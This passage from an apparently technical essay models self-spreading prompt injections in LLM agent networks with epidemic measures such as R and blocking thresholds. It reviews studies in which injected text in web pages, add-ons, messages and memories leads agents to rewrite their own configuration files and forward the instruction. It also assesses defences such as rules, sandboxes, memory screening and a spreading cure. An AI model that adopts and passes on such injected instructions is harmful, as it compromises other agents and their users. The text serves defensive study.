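The equations for reach describe large populations, so they can mislead for a small team even when their average is right. Suppose six agents all exchange messages, and an infected agent has a single 40% chance of infecting each of the other five. The final-size equation for R = 2 gives a reach of 80%, and the average for this team is 81% of the other five agents. But all five become infected in 60% of outbreaks, none do in 8%, and some but not all do in the remaining third.

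With social reinforcement, the split can be sharper. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's study, identical runs with 30 agents near the tipping point ended with either most agents believing the claim or few. An operator who saw only one run would not know the other outcome was possible. If repeated runs from the same start form two clusters, the forecast should give the probability of each. For a small team, simulating every agent a few thousand times takes little compute and avoids the large-population equations.

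### Model updates

When a provider replaces a model, the rates at which agents adopt an instruction, pass it on, keep it in memory and correct themselves can all change on the same day. The forecast can then be too high or too low, since more capable models were not reliably more resistant in *Mind Viruses*.

A model update looks different from an adapting attacker because all agents on the new model change at once, whatever text they read. An operator can check for this by running the same set of trials before and after each update. The operator needs about 80 trials on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the transmission probability from 20% to 40%, which takes R from 1 to 2 if agents have five contacts. The forecast also has to start from the current number of infected agents, because an update replaces the model but leaves infected files and memories in place.

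### Does a rough R still rank designs?

Despite all these errors, a defender can still use R to compare designs. If every transmission probability in the next-generation matrix is too high by the same factor, R is too high by that factor too, and the designs keep the same order. This holds when the designs use the same model and differ in something that multiplies R, such as the number of messages each agent sends. The defender still can't tell from the ranking whether the better design is below the threshold.

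The argument is weaker for comparisons between networks. In the simulations by Baumann and Starnini, an R with one transmission probability for all links would rank the network with hubs as the most dangerous, the random network with five links per agent second and the one with two links last. Three of the four posts followed that order, but the gun-rights post reached half of the agents from about 3% initial sharers on the network with two links and needed 6% on the one with five. The clustered networks of Banerjee and Moghaddas also reversed the predicted order. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, susceptibility at the entry point differed fourfold between models, but the order of the models in the chain made no detectable difference, so ranking the arrangements by R would not have helped.

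R can also be equal for designs with very different risks. In the earlier example, each agent had five contacts, all the agents ran on one model, and R was 2 on average. If half the agents run on a second model instead, and a given text works on each model with probability 0.4, independently of the other, R is still 2 on average.

| Outcome | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Any large outbreak | 40% | 62% |
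| Outbreak that infects more than half of the agents | 40% | 16% |

An operator would choose one model to avoid every outbreak, but two if they could survive losing half of the agents. R cannot rank these designs, even when measured precisely, because they differ in which agents become infected together.

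## Using the threshold to choose defences

A forecast of R also sets a target for defence. If a defence blocks a share b of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed, R falls to (1 − b)R, which is below 1 when

b > 1 − 1/R.

The file-sharing assistants had an R of 1.66, so the target is 40%. The highest value in *AgentWorm*, 4.2, gives a target of 76%, but that value is the number of infections per cycle. Over a whole infection of 20 cycles, R is 84 and the target is 99%. The study's continuous-time ratio of 32 suggests a target of 97%. In the study's own equations, however, blocking 97% leaves the ratio at 2.3, still above 1, because β depends on the logarithm of infections per cycle.

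The target is as uncertain as R. The 95% interval for the file-sharing assistants, 1.2 to 2.1, gives targets from 17% to 52%, and a cautious operator would aim for the top of that range or higher. Outbreaks can still be sizeable just below the threshold. Blocking 70% of transmissions would lower R from 1.66 to 0.5, and the average outbreak would then include two agents.

### When the target misleads

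The rule assumes that a defence blocks the same share of every type of transmission. In the earlier example with files, an infected agent on average infected 0.6 others by message and left behind 0.5 infected files, each of which infected 1.2 readers. Blocking 12% of messages, 12% of file writes and 12% of file reads would bring this system below the threshold. A filter that checks only messages would have to block a third of them. If each file infected more than two readers, the files could sustain the outbreak alone, and even a perfect message filter would not stop it.

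An operator who ignores uneven contacts can also set the target too low. In the network with hubs that Passaro and colleagues used, an operator might calculate an R of 1.5 from the average number of links and aim to block 33%. The true R would be about 3.3, so the correct target would be 70%.

Repeated exposure causes a different error, because the target refers to infections, while most filters check individual reads. Suppose a filter catches an infected file on 80% of reads, and a single miss is enough to infect an agent. If misses are independent between reads, an agent that opens the file five times has a 67% chance of infection. If the filter always gives the same result for the same file, the chance stays at 20%.

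*Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that infected files can also reinfect cleaned agents. *Mind Viruses* adds that once much of a network is infected, operators would have to reset most infected agents at the same time to stop the instruction from spreading back to the rest.

### Which factor a defence reduces

The table sorts defences by the factor of R they mainly reduce.

| Factor | Defences |
|---|---|
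| Contacts | Fewer readers per message, smaller groups |
| Delivery | Checks on messages and files that pass between agents |
| Adoption | Rules, warnings and source labels |
| Retention | Sandboxes, screening of memory writes |
| Retransmission | Warnings against passing requests on, limits on uploads to outside servers |
| Infectious time | Faster clean-up, a spreading cure, withdrawal of infected files |

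If defences against different factors fail independently, the fractions of transmissions they let through multiply, so two defences that each block half of all transmissions together block 75%. The table omits some popular defences because they limit the damage an infected agent does but don't change how infectious it is.

### Rules, command blocking and sandboxes

*AgentWorm* tested defences on four of its five models. It first tested written rules in the files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The wording came from material that OpenClaw users publish. Each level in the table includes the rules above it.

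| Rules | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Treat outside content as data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Never change own files on outside instructions | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The rise from 65% to 75% for the add-on could easily be chance. The strictest rules cut overall success by 43%. If onward transmission fell by the same share, that would just meet the 40% target for the file-sharing assistants but fall far short of the 99% needed for *AgentWorm*'s most susceptible model. The researchers found in the logs that the rule and the injected text often ended up in the same configuration file. The model gave both the same authority and followed whichever was more concrete.

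Next, the researchers restricted commands, either by allowing only a few that read files or by switching off the command line. The share of agents that ran the harmful command fell from 71% to zero, but the share that saved the instruction fell only from 79% to 75%, and the share that forwarded it fell only from 76% to 70%. R would therefore fall by only about 8%. Agents could still save the instruction because OpenClaw agents edit their configuration through a separate file-writing tool, which the restriction doesn't cover. An operator who looked only for harmful commands, the most visible symptom, would wrongly conclude that the instruction had stopped spreading.

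A sandbox worked much better. OpenClaw can run all of an agent's tools in a temporary container, which it discards at the end of the session along with any changes to the configuration file. With the sandbox on, no agent saved, ran or forwarded the instruction in any trial. The sandbox stops this attack because the attack needs a saved file. An instruction that spreads within a single session, as in the message chains of Lee and Tiwari, would not need one. The sandbox may also discard changes that the user wanted to keep.

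Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. In April 2026 the researchers collected the 104 OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub. Of the 82 that were readable, three restricted commands and none enabled the sandbox. The 36 backups of users' own configurations and the 14 active deployments had neither control. Twenty-nine of the backups required authentication from anyone contacting the agent, but authentication does not stop an instruction that arrives in an authorised conversation. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, and zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. But both controls are off by default and can be a nuisance. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before loosening the setting.

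### Why a short warning did so much better

In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, adding one paragraph to the default identity file stopped nearly all spread, though the researchers had not tried to optimise it. The paragraph said that some other agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent was an example of this and should be refused.

They then tried to defeat the warning by evolving new versions of their four action instructions against agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none spread beyond one hop, and most failed to convince even the first agent. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. Such an agent still does damage but adds nothing to R.

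The wording probably explains part of the contrast with *AgentWorm*. To apply *AgentWorm*'s strictest rule, an agent has to recognise that a request comes from an outsider and that a routine-looking set-up step would change its own files. The warning describes an instruction that asks to be passed on, which is easier to spot because an attacker can't disguise that request as easily as the instruction's source. Subtler text than the researchers' search produced might still get past the warning, and content that spreads without any such request, like the number preferences in *Thought Virus*, probably would.

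The tests also differed in most other ways. In *Mind Viruses*, one agent had to persuade another by message. *AgentWorm*'s most successful route was an add-on, whose installation steps an agent normally follows. Its direct messages are a closer comparison, but they succeeded 35% of the time even under the strictest rules. Infected agents could try repeatedly, and the target models included the compliant Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither study tested the other's rules. Running *AgentWorm*'s trials with the *Mind Viruses* warning would show how much of the gap comes from the wording, and an operator could run the same test on their own agents in an afternoon. Until then, a forecast that assumes a warning gives near-total immunity is safe only for agents and routes like those in *Mind Viruses*.

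### Labels and checks between agents

A source label identifies who wrote a message but doesn't show whether the agent reading it should obey it. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, which lowered the attack's success by only 5%.

Labels worked much better when combined with other defences. Marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's, stopped every attack until the researchers adapted the injected text, after which 76% succeeded. Labels and marking together stopped every attack. When labels were combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request, 3% of attacks succeeded. If labels and marking had failed independently, about 72% of attacks would have succeeded against the two together, so the effect of a combination has to be measured rather than calculated by multiplying the separate success rates. These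 tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with handwritten attacks, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated text might get past the labels.

Other defences inspect or authenticate what passes between agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, an ICML workshop paper, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four of these defences on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 texts for each type, on three older models, including GPT-4o, and reported the highest success rate for each type.

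| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Attacks via the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Content checks at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
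| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, according to the paper. Weighting the paper's category results by the number of attack types in each reproduces the 31.2% but gives 3.2% with all four defences, so they may be slightly more effective than stated. The content checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text, and the four defences together made a typical task 4.7% slower.

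A cut from 31.2% to 4.2% would bring any R up to 7.4 below the threshold if transmission fell in proportion. But Paul and Nandy counted actions outside an agent's permitted role, and did not measure whether the instruction spread to other agents. The result for signatures is particularly doubtful for self-copying text, because infected agents can sign what they write, as they can in a gossip network. A record of origin could still help if agents refused instructions that trace back to an outside document. Paul and Nandy also settled on the attack texts before adding the defences, and their paper cites a review in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

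### Screening memories and popular files

An instruction that spreads through memory can also be stopped when the agent tries to save it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this by asking an off-the-shelf classifier whether lists of memories showed signs of prompt injection. The classifier flagged all 104 infected lists and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 lists to which the researchers had added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering.

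The researchers then asked the classifier whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to 4 of 24, mostly on data-handling checklists. The classifier still caught the main attack every time, as well as 11 of 12 versions in different styles. With the original question, it missed 4 of 5 false beliefs stored without any instruction. An assistant could therefore still adopt the attacker's goal, but without directions for spreading it.

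If the classifier missed one infected memory in twelve, R would fall from 1.66 to 0.14. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers tested the classifier on saved memories rather than during an outbreak, and nobody had tuned the attack to evade it. The researchers also suggest letting assistants upload files only to approved servers. That would block the service that restored the injected text, so its spread would then depend on the assistants' own imperfect copying.

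Screening files works better when it targets the assistants that spread the instruction most. In the populations of 30, the top fifth of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions. Blocking everything they passed on would lower R to about 0.5, whereas blocking the output of a random fifth would lower it only to 1.3. An operator can't identify the biggest spreaders in advance, though the number of readers each assistant has is a reasonable guide, so the real gain would fall somewhere between the two. Targeting would help less with GPT-5.6 Luna, where the top fifth caused 49% of transmissions.

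The check also has to be quick. Half of all transmissions by file happened within three time steps of the file being saved, so a scan every ten steps would come too late for many of them. Screening a file when an assistant saves it, or before anyone else opens it, would avoid the delay. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends giving widely shared files priority but does not test how much this reduces spread.

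### A cure that spreads

A defender can release a cure that spreads by the same route as the attack, instead of protecting every agent. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in the *Agent Smith* setting, where randomly paired agents pass a malicious image from memory to memory. The defender controlled 4 of 128 agents. When one of the four detected a suspicious answer, it made a harmless image designed to rank above the malicious one in memory searches. Other agents then retrieved the harmless image instead and passed it on.

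The ranking in the memory search serves the same purpose as the timestamps on Xerox's death certificates, so the language model doesn't have to decide whether to heed a notice. The researchers proved that, in their equations, the infection disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the malicious image converts cured ones.

After 50 rounds, at most 3% of agents were infected, compared with 94% to 99% without the cure. But 84% to 92% had been infected at some point by round 32. The cure can't start to spread until the attack reaches one of the four agents and that agent recognises it, so it doesn't change the initial R. With 16 such agents, the peak fell to about 40% of the population. This kind of cure suits an attack whose damage builds up over time, such as one that keeps distorting agents' answers, but it is a poor defence against one that steals a password the first time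 it runs.

The detector was wrong in 11% of cases even when it checked three turns of conversation, but the four agents usually saw the malicious image several times, which gave them more chances to spot it. When an attacker built a new image from the cure, a second outbreak followed with a much lower peak. *Cowpox* tested only this setting, and its method depends on agents choosing images by a score that the defender can raise. A text-based cure would have to persuade agents, as the warned agents in *Mind Viruses* did when they talked infected ones into rewriting their files.

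### How many links agents can afford

Having fewer agents read each message lowers R whatever the wording of the attack, and this can matter more than using a more resistant model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of LLM trading systems, calculates R as the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that a reader obeys the instruction and passes it on. Making a model ten times as resistant therefore doesn't lower R if ten times as many agents read each message. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in the study crosses the threshold once there are more than ten agents. This may overstate the risk, because the study uses injection success rates that don't require the reader to pass anything on.

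But agents also use their links to correct one another. Niu and colleagues worked out when a network can have enough links for accuracy but few enough to keep R below 1. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote over its own and its neighbours' answers. All answers are independent and equally likely to be right, so more neighbours make the vote more accurate. Let k* be the smallest number of neighbours that gives the required accuracy, q the chance that an exposed agent adopts a false claim, and τ the number of exposures per link during an infection.

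R is qτ times the spectral radius, which is never smaller than the average number of links per agent. If every agent has at least k* links, then

R ≥ qτk*.

If qτk* is 1 or more, no network meets both requirements. If it is below 1 and a network exists in which every agent has exactly k* links, that network meets both, and no other sufficiently accurate network has a lower R. Hubs only add risk in this model, since they raise the spectral radius without helping the agents that have the fewest links.

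In their example, 32 agents each answer correctly 65% of the time, and the vote has to be right 90% of the time. This takes 17 votes, so each agent needs 16 neighbours. Each link carries 0.12 exposures per infection.

| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim | R with 16 links each | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
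| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

In the last row, cutting links can't solve the problem, because any network sparse enough to stop the claim is too sparse for accurate votes. With R at 1.28, the 16-link network is safe if verification stops more than 22% of adoptions, which is the blocking target. If verification stops half of them, the network can have up to 24 links.

The conflict disappears if each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, because R then doesn't depend on the number of links. The conflict gets worse if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do, because more neighbours then improve the vote less than the calculation assumes. If all the agents always gave the same answer, adding links would not raise accuracy above 65%.
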